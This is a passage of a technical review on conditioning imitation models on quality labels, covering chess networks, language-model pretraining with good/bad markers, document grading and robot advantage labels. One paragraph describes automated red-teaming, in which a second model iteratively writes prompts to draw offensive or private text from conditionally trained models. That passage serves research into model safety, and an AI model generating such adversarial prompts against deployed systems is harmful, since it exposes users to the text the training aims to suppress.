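$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

Here p is the imitation policy, Q(s, a) is the value that the search finds for move a, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like the trust-region methods described earlier, this method takes a limited step away from imitated behaviour. The penalty discourages moves that humans of the requested rating would almost never consider, but such a move can still overcome the penalty if the search finds that it wins.

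Fixed search and adaptive search both explored 50 continuations per move on average, but adaptive search concentrated its effort where humans stop to think. Against players rated 2500, fixed search played at 2318 and adaptive search at 2528, a gain of about 200 points. Against weak opponents, search made calibration slightly worse. Adaptive search played at 1196 against players rated 1100, and plain sampling was closer to their rating.

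Search also raised Allie's strength at the top by almost 400 points, while its move-matching accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Move-matching accuracy therefore cannot measure playing strength, because it barely changes across the gap between a good club player and an expert.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that Allie learned everything, including its estimates of who will win, from human games. But the rating label alone did not produce play at 2500. Allie had to search, comparing moves by their consequences, which is the explicit optimization that return-conditioned models were supposed to avoid.

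The ratings are somewhat uncertain. If the games were spread evenly over five systems and eight groups of opponents, each combination would have fewer than 200 games, and chance would typically move a rating by about 25 points in an even match and by more in a one-sided one. That is small compared with the 350-point shortfall, but not compared with the average error of 49. Zhang and colleagues describe adaptive search as grandmaster strength, but a Lichess blitz rating of 2500 is not equivalent to a World Chess Federation rating of 2500. The opponents also knew they were playing a program.

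Requests for very low ratings have had less study. Siu and Istead built a model that takes the rating from an ordinary sentence. It uses a frozen Leela network, trained for strong play, and adds trainable parts that adjust its moves to the requested rating. The model's move probabilities changed fairly smoothly with the rating, but it drifted back towards stronger play at ratings far below those in its training games, which came from Lichess and included no ratings below 600. The frozen network seems to dominate at ratings the training games don't cover. Siu and Istead tested the model only on recorded positions, so how strongly it plays at each rating is unknown.

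### What a low rating does inside Maia-2

A chess model set to play at a beginner's rating might represent the board less accurately, or it might represent the same information and use it differently to choose moves. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) tried to determine which happens in Maia-2.

Researchers wrote programs that check a position for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a certain piece is under threat. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read each concept from the numbers inside the network. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating categories, which suggests that requesting a low rating does not erase the concepts. A probe trained at one rating also worked at the others.

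This stability comes partly from Maia-2's architecture. The model computes its board features before the rating enters, and the later layers add to those features instead of replacing them, so most facts about the board should stay readable at any rating.

In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2's internal numbers at a low rating contain enough information to choose the right move. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at the highest, and switches only once in between. They then froze all of the network except its output layer, which converts the internal numbers into move probabilities, and retrained that layer to choose the best move at every rating. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts and tested it on new positions involving that concept.

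| Ratings requested | Best move found, original output layer | Best move found, retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The starting figure of 14.4% is low by design, since the positions are ones where the model fails at the lowest rating. But an output layer can only reweight the numbers it receives, so those numbers must already have contained the information needed to find most of these moves. A new layer trained only on the network's internal numbers at the highest rating did almost as well, reaching 80.0% in the lowest band, so a translation from numbers to moves that works for an expert request also works for a beginner request.

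Jiao and colleagues also amplified the internal features most closely associated with each concept, without retraining the network. The best move then appeared 42.7% of the time in the lowest band, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. This result is weaker than the output-layer one but supports the same conclusion.

The improvement does not make Maia-2 a better chess player in general. An output layer trained on one concept did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, except in the lowest band. To use the new layers in a game, someone would have to know in advance which concept mattered in each position. The experiment also covered only positions that Maia-2 already solves at its highest rating, so it did not test moves that the model never finds.

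The concepts are also limited to facts about the current board, and none of the 172 requires looking several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues had already used probes on the same model. Their probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position became more accurate as the requested rating rose, while their probes for simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, did not. Judging who stands better is harder than seeing which piece is attacked, and a low rating may change what the network computes for that harder judgment.

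Retraining the output layer shows where the better moves can be recovered, but not where the original model suppresses them. Maia-2's output layer is the same for every rating, so the rating must act earlier, in the attention layers. Jiao and colleagues say that the mechanism they describe may not be the only one, and that language models asked to imitate a novice may work differently.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

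In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied where the rating has its effect in the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3. This network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which move information between squares. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the network's score for a particular move changed.

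He summarized the results as an average depth, weighting each layer by the effect of removing its heads. If that effect is 3 for layer 2 and 1 for layer 6, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If the effect for layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to (2 × 3 + 6 × 3)/6 = 4, even though the effect for layer 2 hasn't changed.

Something like this happened in Maia-3. Litman's main test used forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, here the king and the queen. As the rating increased from 700 to 2500, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, with an increase at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at every rating. The effect of two later heads on knight forks grew to between four and eight times its size at 700, and at 2500 these heads accounted for 30% of the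 total.

Raising the rating made the model depend on later layers for good moves, but also for quiet moves that threaten nothing and for blunders, which shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. The blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so the shift does not simply reflect greater confidence in the move.

About half or more of the shift for forks occurred between ratings of 700 and 1100. Between 2100 and 2500, the shift was less than 0.1 layers for every piece. So a higher rating label changes the computation a lot at beginner ratings but very little at expert ratings. That would fit Allie's trouble at the highest ratings, although Allie is a different model and nobody has tested the connection.

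Litman notes that people with more expertise plan further ahead, but his results on puzzles give little support to reading the deeper computation as deeper thinking. The shift was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so it did not grow with how far ahead a puzzle required looking. The study has one author and covers one size of model, with only early checks on two others. It measures attention heads but not the rest of each layer, and it does not measure how well the model plays.

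## Can a chess model play better than the players it imitated?

A perfect copy of players rated 1500 would play at 1500, so accurate imitation cannot make a model better than its data. A system can play more strongly in three ways. A user can request a higher rating. The program can lower the sampling temperature, so the model chooses its most likely moves more often than the players did. Or the program can use judgements that don't come from the players, either by searching through continuations during play, as Allie does, or by training on labels from a chess engine. Many systems combine these methods, so a strong result alone isn't enough to tell which one produced it.

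Allie's games against opponents rated 2500 allow one fairly clean comparison between sampling moves and greedy play, which always picks the most likely move. The two versions were given the same requested rating and differed only in temperature. The greedy version was about 120 points stronger, but still fell short of the requested rating.

### What the temperature changes

Before a model draws a move, the program can reshape the model's probabilities with a number τ, the *sampling temperature*. In the usual form it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

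$$p_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model gives three moves the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of τ = 1 leaves them unchanged. At τ = 0.5 they become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at τ = 0.1 the first move has more than 0.99. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

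Lowering the temperature resembles increasing the weight w of Frans and colleagues, but w raises only the chance of success to a power. Temperature does this to the whole probability of a move, including the part that comes from its popularity. Lowering it therefore favours common moves, and makes play stronger only where those moves are also good.

### Three players and four puzzles

Suppose players A, B and C attempt the same three chess puzzles, and each gets a different one wrong. A model learns equally from all three players' answers.

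| Puzzle | A | B | C | Model's probability of the right move | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | 2/3 | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | 2/3 | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | 2/3 | right |

Each player solves two of the three puzzles. A model that samples its answers also solves two on average, because it errs as often as the players did. At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a majority vote among the players. No mistake in the table has a majority, so the model solves all three puzzles, which none of the players did.

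In a fourth puzzle, A and B both play the same tempting wrong move, and C finds the right one. The players now have 2, 2 and 3 points out of 4. The sampling model plays the right move in this puzzle with probability 1/3, so it averages 2⅓ points, which is still the players' average. The low-temperature model plays the wrong move every time and scores 3, which ties C. A second puzzle of this kind would put it behind C. Voting removes mistakes that players make separately, but it makes the model always repeat a mistake that most of them share.

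*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one that built Allie) turned this idea into theorems. It defines transcendence as earning a higher average reward than the best player in the model's data. The theorems assume single decisions, equal shares of data from every player, and perfect training. Under these assumptions, a model that samples at τ = 1 earns exactly the average of the players' rewards, so it can never beat the best of them. Sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always playing the most popular move does.

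The right move doesn't need a majority. Suppose three players each know the right move in a different third of the positions and choose at random among 30 legal moves in the rest. The right move then has a probability of 1/3 + (2/3)/30, or about 0.36, and every other move has about 0.02. The average player is right 36% of the time, but the low-temperature model is always right. One knowledgeable player in three is enough because the other two spread their choices over 30 moves.

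A model can also outplay a single player it imitated. If the player knows the best move in every position but sometimes plays at random, the best move is still the most common one in each position, and sampling at a low temperature removes the random moves. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) summarizes later work that distinguishes averaging out individual errors from combining the specialized strengths of different players.

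Real errors are not spread randomly across positions, because some positions are hard for everyone. *Tracking vs. Deciding* (Li and Jiang, 2026) compared a chess model's blunders with those of human players in about 314,000 positions from rated games. A move counted as a blunder if it worsened the player's position by more than 100 centipawns, the value of one pawn. The model blundered in 49% of the positions where the human blundered and in 7% of those where the human did not. The two may have chosen different bad moves, but the overlap shows that their errors cluster in the same positions, where a vote helps least.

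### Training on weak players only

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained three transformers with 50 million parameters each, one only on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The training text gave the moves and result of each game, character by character, with no ratings and no picture of the board. A user therefore cannot prompt these models to play at a chosen rating, and any gain has to come from the temperature.

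To measure strength, they used Stockfish at three weakened settings. They first had each setting play several hundred games on Lichess against three of the Maia networks, and estimated the settings' ratings at about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each of their own models then played 100 games against each setting. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model with the cap of 1000 reached a rating between 1450 and 1500, and the one with the cap of 1300 reached about 1500. The gain at the lowest cap is large, since by the Elo formula a player with a 450-point lead has an expected score of about 93%. At high temperatures the models did not exceed their caps, as the theorem predicts. The model with the cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

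To find where the gain arose, they took 100 games between Stockfish and the model trained on the weakest players. They compared each of the model's moves at τ = 0.001 with 100 moves drawn from the same position at τ = 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised that chance by only about 2 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40.0%. It changed little in most positions but added more than 5 points in a few. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder at different moments.

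Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated player. As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in the same position and found that the variation shrank as the rating cap rose. However, the measure includes only positions that occur more than 100 times, so it covers mostly openings and endgames.

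Another possible explanation is that networks trained in this way may not get much past 1500 on any human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size, also character by character, on 16 million Lichess games with no rating cap. The games' average rating was 1690, and he judged the model to be weaker than that. If such networks have a ceiling near 1500, they have plenty of room to surpass players capped at 1000 but none to surpass players capped at 1500. The two studies measured ratings differently, so this is only a suspicion. Training a larger network on the same capped games could test it.

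The result holds for the weaker data, and it is an exception to the idea that imitators can play no better than their best teacher. But Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not. If no player in the data ever finds a move, the model gives it a probability near zero, and a lower temperature pushes that probability closer to zero.

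### Removing the weak games

Li and Jiang found that their chess model got worse when they left weak games out of its training data, though one might expect such games to teach it weak moves. Their transformer reads the time control, a rating, a colour and then the moves, each as one item, and never receives the board. The training games came from fast chess on Lichess, with ratings from about 600 to about 2800.

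The study compared two networks of 28 million parameters, one trained on games of all ratings and the other only on bullet games (the fastest common format) rated 2500 or more and blitz games rated 2200 or more, plus extra puzzles.

| | All ratings | Strong games only |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | 1.06% | 1.82% |
| Human moves predicted, opening | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Human moves predicted, middlegame | 43.5% | 39.9% |
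| Human moves predicted, endgame | 46.8% | 40.4% |

The filtered model predicted openings better and everything else worse, and it lost a 100-game match against the unfiltered one. Another network with twice as many parameters, trained only on games rated above 2000, also lost to the unfiltered model, with no wins, 9 losses and 11 draws in 20 games.

Li and Jiang attribute this to the two things their model has to learn, which are to work out from the moves where every piece stands and then to choose a good move. Weak players produce strange positions, which are good practice for locating the pieces, while strong players show which moves are good. To check this, they trained probes to read the board from inside each network. On ordinary positions, both networks' probes identified about 97.5% of squares correctly. On unusual positions, the filtered network was about 1.3 percentage points less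 accurate than the other.

Filtering also hurt performance on the small Atari datasets but not on the robot tasks, probably because the Atari network, like this one, had to learn both to interpret its input and to play from the same recordings.

### Counting the strong games more

Instead of removing weak games, Li and Jiang made them count less. They multiplied the training loss of each game by a weight that rises with the players' average rating. In the moderate version the strongest games weigh 20 times as much as the weakest. This raises the strong games' share of the training signal from about 5% to about 45%. They also built a larger network with 120 million parameters and played matches between the versions:

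| Match | Score of the first model |
|---|---|
| Small weighted v small unweighted | 58.5% |
| Large unweighted v small unweighted | 56.5% |
| Large weighted v large unweighted | 58.5% |
| Large weighted v small unweighted | 79.0% |

By the Elo formula, a score of 58.5% corresponds to an advantage of about 60 Elo points, and 79% to about 230. The two changes together gained more than the sum of their separate effects. The matches had only 100 to 200 games each, and the first three results only just pass the usual test for statistical significance.

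The large weighted model played 253 rated bullet games on Lichess without search. It won 149, lost 74 and drew 30, and reached a rating of 2570, which is in the top 1% of players in that format. That is far above the average rating in its data, but the data included games at ratings up to about 2800, so the model did not surpass the best players it imitated. Li and Jiang do not state which rating they requested for these games, so we can't tell from this result how much the rating input contributed.

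Li and Jiang then gave the strongest games about 200 times the weight of the weakest and trained on 100 million games instead of 50 million. The loss on held-out games improved from 1.48 to about 1.40, but the model played worse, and very badly in endgames. They conclude that weak games give a model practice in locating the pieces, and that this one had again had too little of it. However, this version made no illegal moves, which is hard to reconcile with a model that has lost track of the board. The amount of data also changed along with the weighting, so the cause is not settled.

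The extreme weighting also stopped the rating input from working. With moderate weighting, the model set to 2600 beat the same model set to 1200 by 27 games to 13. With extreme weighting, the result was 17 to 16, no better than chance. This is probably because weak games supplied only about 0.5% of the training signal, so the model had little signal from which to learn what the label 1200 meant. Upside-down reinforcement learning can lose the ability to follow commands for low returns in the same way.

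When two players are 1,400 points apart, the stronger one should win practically every game. Ignoring draws, a score of 27 to 13 corresponds to a difference of only about 130 points. The model that played best therefore followed the requested rating only weakly, at least in this small test.

Temperature also affected which model won. Li and Jiang played models from two stages of the same training run against each other. At a temperature of 0.1, the earlier model won by 49 games to 28, but at 0.3, the later model won by 43 to 39. Further training had mostly changed the less likely moves, which matter more at higher temperatures because the model samples them more often.

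A narrower dataset can still help once a model has learned how the board works. In a preliminary experiment, Li and Jiang trained the large model further on 60,000 games by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, and it gained about 50 to 100 points. Five similar attempts with the small model, using collections of strong games by many players, all made it weaker.

### Requests at the top of the scale and above it

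Allie's skill scale has no upper limit. For a requested rating of 3500, its formula gives the weak vector a weight of −0.2 and the strong vector a weight of 1.2, an input the network never trained on.

There seems to be no published controlled test that requests a rating above the highest in a chess model's training data and measures how well the model plays. The closest evidence is for a rating within the data. When Allie was asked to play at 2500 and sampled its moves, it fell about 350 points short. A model that falls short of the top ratings in its training data is unlikely to play better when asked for a higher one, although only a test could rule it out. Researchers have run such tests on control tasks, with mixed results.

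Hauser, in *Chess-Bot-3000 250M*, describes a transformer trained on about 100 million Lichess games, with rating labels that run from 0 to 3500 in steps of 100 and so extend above the human range. The model also takes a label for the winner, so a user can request a game that Black wins. Luck weakens this label as it does return labels, because Black can win by playing well or because White blunders, and the model controls only Black's moves.

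People ask general language models for strong play through the text of the prompt. Records of chess games usually begin with a header that lists the players' names and ratings, so a user can write a header for a game between two famous grandmasters and let the model continue it. The header serves the same purpose as a rating label. No controlled study seems to have changed only the names or ratings in the header and measured the difference in playing strength.

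The existing evidence is closer to anecdote. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes games against GPT-3.5 with a prompt that began by calling the model a chess grandmaster and repeated the full record of the game before every move. With this prompt, the model played legal moves for the first 20 to 30 moves, at a level of roughly 1000. In ordinary conversation, it could no longer find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The prompt added both the grandmaster title and the game record, and the post attributes the improvement to the record because it looks like the games in the training text. GPT-4, the next model, could play legally for a long time without the special prompt, so the prompt made less difference.

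### Changing the rating inside the network

Karvonen's model isn't given the players' ratings, but it estimates their strength from the game. A linear probe on its activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. Estimating strength helps the model predict the next move because strong and weak players tend to play different moves.

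He then changed this estimate directly. He recorded the network's internal numbers between turns 25 and 35 in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The difference, called a *skill vector*, is a list of 512 numbers for each layer. Adding a small multiple of it during play moves the network towards the state it is in when it processes strong players' games, and subtracting it does the reverse.

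In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, rated about 1300. The games started from the normal position in half of the conditions and from a position reached by 20 random moves in the other half. The table gives the score for the larger network, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
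| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random openings explain the largest gain. Players who begin with 20 random moves are presumably bad, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as weak. The unchanged model therefore continued them with weak players' moves, as a good predictor should. Adding the vector overrode that estimate and multiplied the score by 2.6, though Karvonen notes in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that this restored only about half of the lost performance.

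From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the model's rating by about 23 points by the Elo formula, while subtracting it lowered the rating by nearly 500. Karvonen suggests that there was little room for improvement because the average player in the data was already stronger than the model. Asking for higher skill brought out ability that the network had but was not using, and from the normal position it was already using nearly all of its ability. Adding more of the vector did not help either. With too much, the model produced illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen kept only settings that left more than 98% of its moves legal.

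### Labels from an engine

Human games also limit these models because even the best label can only prompt them for moves that people played. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) took positions from 10 million Lichess games by players of widely varying strength, but replaced the human moves as the training target with Stockfish 16's estimates of the chance of winning. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, producing about 15 billion labelled moves.

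The 270-million-parameter transformer in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from the position and the move. To play, it runs once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance, without examining the moves that could follow. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents on Lichess.

Allie is a larger transformer, but without search it played more than 600 points below that. The gap is good evidence that a transformer can play much better than Allie without search, and that the human labels are a large part of what limits Allie's strength. The comparison is not controlled, however. Allie takes the moves of the game as input, while Ruoss and colleagues' network takes the position and evaluates each legal move separately, which requires more computation per turn.

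The rating of 2895 comes from 174 games against humans, and the same model reached only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because ratings in the two groups are not directly comparable, humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also let Stockfish choose among the model's top moves in overwhelmingly won positions, to stop the model from drifting between winning plans.

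The form of the label matters as well as its source. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained three networks of 9 million parameters on the same number of examples. One predicted the value of each move, one predicted the value of each position, and one imitated Stockfish's best move. The two that predicted values were about 250 and 260 rating points stronger than the imitator. A value gives the network more information per example because it measures how good a move or position is, whereas a best-move label only identifies the right choice.

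Even a network trained on an engine's moves does worse in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of the same size to imitate Stockfish's best moves, after removing certain kinds of positions from the training data, such as those with three white queens. On positions like those in training, the network chose Stockfish's move 56% of the time. On the removed kinds, it still played legal moves 97% of the time but chose Stockfish's move only about 30% of the time.

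The engine also sets a new limit on the network's strength. Against other programs, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move is rated 2713, more than 400 points above the network that learned from it. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network trained this way could outperform its teacher by much. Search does not have this limit, because it compares the consequences of moves during play. In their tournament, AlphaZero's move-choosing network was rated 1620 alone. With 400 simulated continuations per move and its own network for judging positions, AlphaZero was rated 2502.

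## Does the method carry over to language models and robots?

The chess networks that learned from Stockfish show that a quality label can come from another program instead of the result of the game. Language models and robots need such labels because ordinary text has no score and a robot's attempt at a task usually yields only success or failure. Researchers in both fields therefore use one program to judge quality and train a second model by imitation, with the judgements in its input.

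### Marking text as good or bad

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The collection contains insults, private addresses and untidy code, and a good predictor reproduces them. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a remedy called *conditional training*. An automatic scorer, or reward model, rates each sentence of a document, or each line of computer code. The program puts a marker in front of each sentence or line, "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" otherwise, and pretraining runs as usual on the marked text.

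Suppose a forum comment reads "Thanks for the photo. The garden looks lovely. You are an idiot." The first two sentences get the good marker and the third gets the bad one. The model still learns some English from the third sentence, but it also learns to associate insults with the bad marker. To generate text, the program begins with the good marker. It also sets the probability of both markers to zero, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), so the model cannot produce a bad marker partway through.

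Luck has almost no effect on these labels, because a sentence's score depends only on its text. The weak point is the scorer, because if it rated subtle insults as good, the model would learn to produce them when prompted for good text.

Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. On the first task, a classifier estimated the probability that each of a model's samples was offensive. The average was 0.0141 after plain pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The same classifier had labeled the training data, so the result measures how well the model follows the classifier, and people might judge the samples differently.

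Filtering was a strong competitor, as it was on the robot benchmarks. Korbak and colleagues discarded documents with low average scores and trained repeatedly on the rest until the amount of training text matched that of the other methods. Filtering had the best or second-best score on every task, and it beat the markers on code style. But on personal information and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely the model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the markers apply to single sentences while the filter removes whole documents, including their good sentences. The difference in size matters, since they found that markers worked substantially better on sentences and lines than on larger pieces of text.

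Conditional training matched plain pretraining on most tests of general ability, but did worse on HumanEval, which checks whether generated programs work. Only filtering matched plain pretraining there, when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. The good marker in this task stood for tidy code, which need not be correct.

Korbak and colleagues also multiplied the training loss of each sentence by a weight that rises with its score, as Li and Jiang did with chess games. This improved the scores only slightly and greatly reduced general ability.

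The markers also worked better when they were present from the start. On personal information, a model trained with markers throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for a model trained with them only in the second half and 0.0023 for one trained with them only in the last tenth.

None of this made the models safe against a determined user. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts to draw out bad text, reusing the most successful prompts as examples in each new round. On offensive text and personal information, conditional training still scored up to ten times better than plain pretraining after ten rounds. But the scores got worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

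One likely reason is that the marker is only one item in a long text, and the rest of the text also affects what the model predicts next. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this competition by sending the labels through a separate part of the network that the text cannot alter. Their 400-million-parameter model followed its labels and resisted adversarial prompts better than a matched model without the separate part. The evidence is indirect, since their labels describe the content of the upcoming text and not its quality. But it resembles the finding that Decision Transformers gave little attention to the requested return until Tanaka and colleagues added a separate connection for it.

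### Grading documents to make a more capable model

Korbak and colleagues used labels to suppress unwanted text. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used them to make larger models better at mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A language model rates each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, and the overall score becomes one of five grades from "low" to "high". The grade is placed before the document as ordinary words, and the user later puts a grade before a question in the same way.

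They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on about 106 billion pieces of text, and graded only the mathematical and programming documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Trained without grades | Trained with grades |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
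| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| Average over all tests | 43.1 | 48.7 |

A prefix such as "high" might help any model, so Cui and colleagues gave the model trained without grades the same choice of prefixes. In a further experiment, they continued training an existing model. A model trained with grades but used without them did about as well as one trained without grades, so the improvement appeared only when the user supplied a grade.

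Cui and colleagues report that training with grades reached the same scores as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used by the judge. The judge's full critique, one or two sentences on each document, worked better than other forms of feedback, by 2.6 points on average.

The gains were much smaller in *supervised finetuning*, a later stage of training on a small set of carefully chosen examples. The average score rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets, and the programming score fell by 0.9 on one of them. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the data, which people had already selected for quality. Russo's theorem also suggests that gains would be smaller on such data.

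### Labelling a robot's actions

A robot folding laundry makes thousands of small movements, but its success is clear only at the end. Labeling every movement in a successful attempt as good would include the clumsy ones. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, instead label each action by whether it went better than expected. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of two robot arms.

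First they train a second network, the *value function*, to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Each step costs 1 point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so the value V of a situation is minus the expected number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares this prediction before and after the next N = 50 steps:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

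Here o is what the robot observes and r is the reward. Suppose the value function predicts 600 more steps when a robot begins to fold a sleeve. If it predicts 520 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If the sleeve slips and the value function instead predicts 580 more, the advantage is −50 − 580 + 600 = −30.

An action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the text "Advantage: positive", and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". In the model's input, this text sits between the instruction and the actions. The threshold differs between tasks. In pretraining, about 30% of the recorded human demonstrations count as positive, and in later rounds about 40% of the robot's own attempts do. Luck within the 50 steps can still give an action a positive label, but later events affect the label only through the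 value function's prediction.

Every task has positive examples, so asking for "positive" never goes beyond the data. The user also doesn't need to choose a target return, and the program doesn't need to subtract rewards from it.

After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, Amin and colleagues specialize the model for one task at a time:

1. Train the model further on demonstrations of the task, all labelled positive.
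2. Let the robot attempt the task. A person may take over and correct it.
3. Train the value function on all the attempts so far.
4. Label every action again and train the model on all of them, good and bad. Corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the person acted well.

Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated. Amin and colleagues tested the final model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, with time limits from 200 to 600 seconds. It completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the model after step 1 on espresso and the harder laundry task, and failed about half as often. It succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts on every task except the harder laundry one, where they measured success on button-up shirts.

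Those gains mix the effect of the labels with that of new data and human corrections. A simpler laundry task, with T-shirts and shorts, shows the labels' effect more clearly because nobody corrected the robot. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robot completed 50% more items per hour. Amin and colleagues also tried two other training methods on the same task and data. Weighting each action by its advantage gave a reasonable success rate but a slower robot. A version of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, also fell far short of training with labels. Labels did better than weights here, as they did for Korbak and colleagues' language models, but this comparison covers a single task on the company's own robots.

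In a final test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the test, so it is unclear how much human corrections contributed.

### Pushing harder than the label

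With only two labels, a user who has asked for "positive" has nothing higher to ask for. *Classifier-free guidance*, the diffusion-model technique behind the weight w of Frans and colleagues, provides a way to push further. It compares one network's predictions with and without the label, which the program leaves out of some training examples (30% of them for π\*0.6). The ratio of the two probabilities shows how strongly the label favours each action, and guidance raises that ratio to a power w:

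$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{good})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the chance that the action earns the label, so this policy is the same as the one with the chance of success raised to a power w. This version doesn't require estimating that chance.

At the guarded gate, where the player sneaks 10% of the time, the label "success" multiplies the probability of sneaking by 2.5 and that of fighting by about 0.83. At w = 1, the formula gives the probabilities conditioned on that label. At w = 3, sneaking gets a weight of 0.10 × 2.5³ ≈ 1.56 and fighting 0.90 × 0.83³ ≈ 0.52. After rescaling, the model sneaks 75% of the time.

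| Power w | Sneaks | Fights | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no label) | 10% | 90% | 24% |
| 1 (label alone) | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | 59% |

Frans and colleagues proved that, for any value of w, guidance never lowers the expected return below that of the unlabelled model if a better action is always at least as likely to earn the label as a worse one. Under this condition, guidance multiplies the probabilities of better actions by factors at least as large as those for worse actions, so the average quality of the chosen action cannot fall.

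They also compared guidance with advantage weighting on 17 simulated robot tasks, using the same value estimates and the same kind of generative model for both. Guidance scored higher on 14 tasks, lower on two and the same on one, though several gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. They suggest that weighting wastes data because a few heavily weighted examples dominate each training step. However, they chose the best w for each task by trying several values, which takes trial episodes, just as choosing a target return does.

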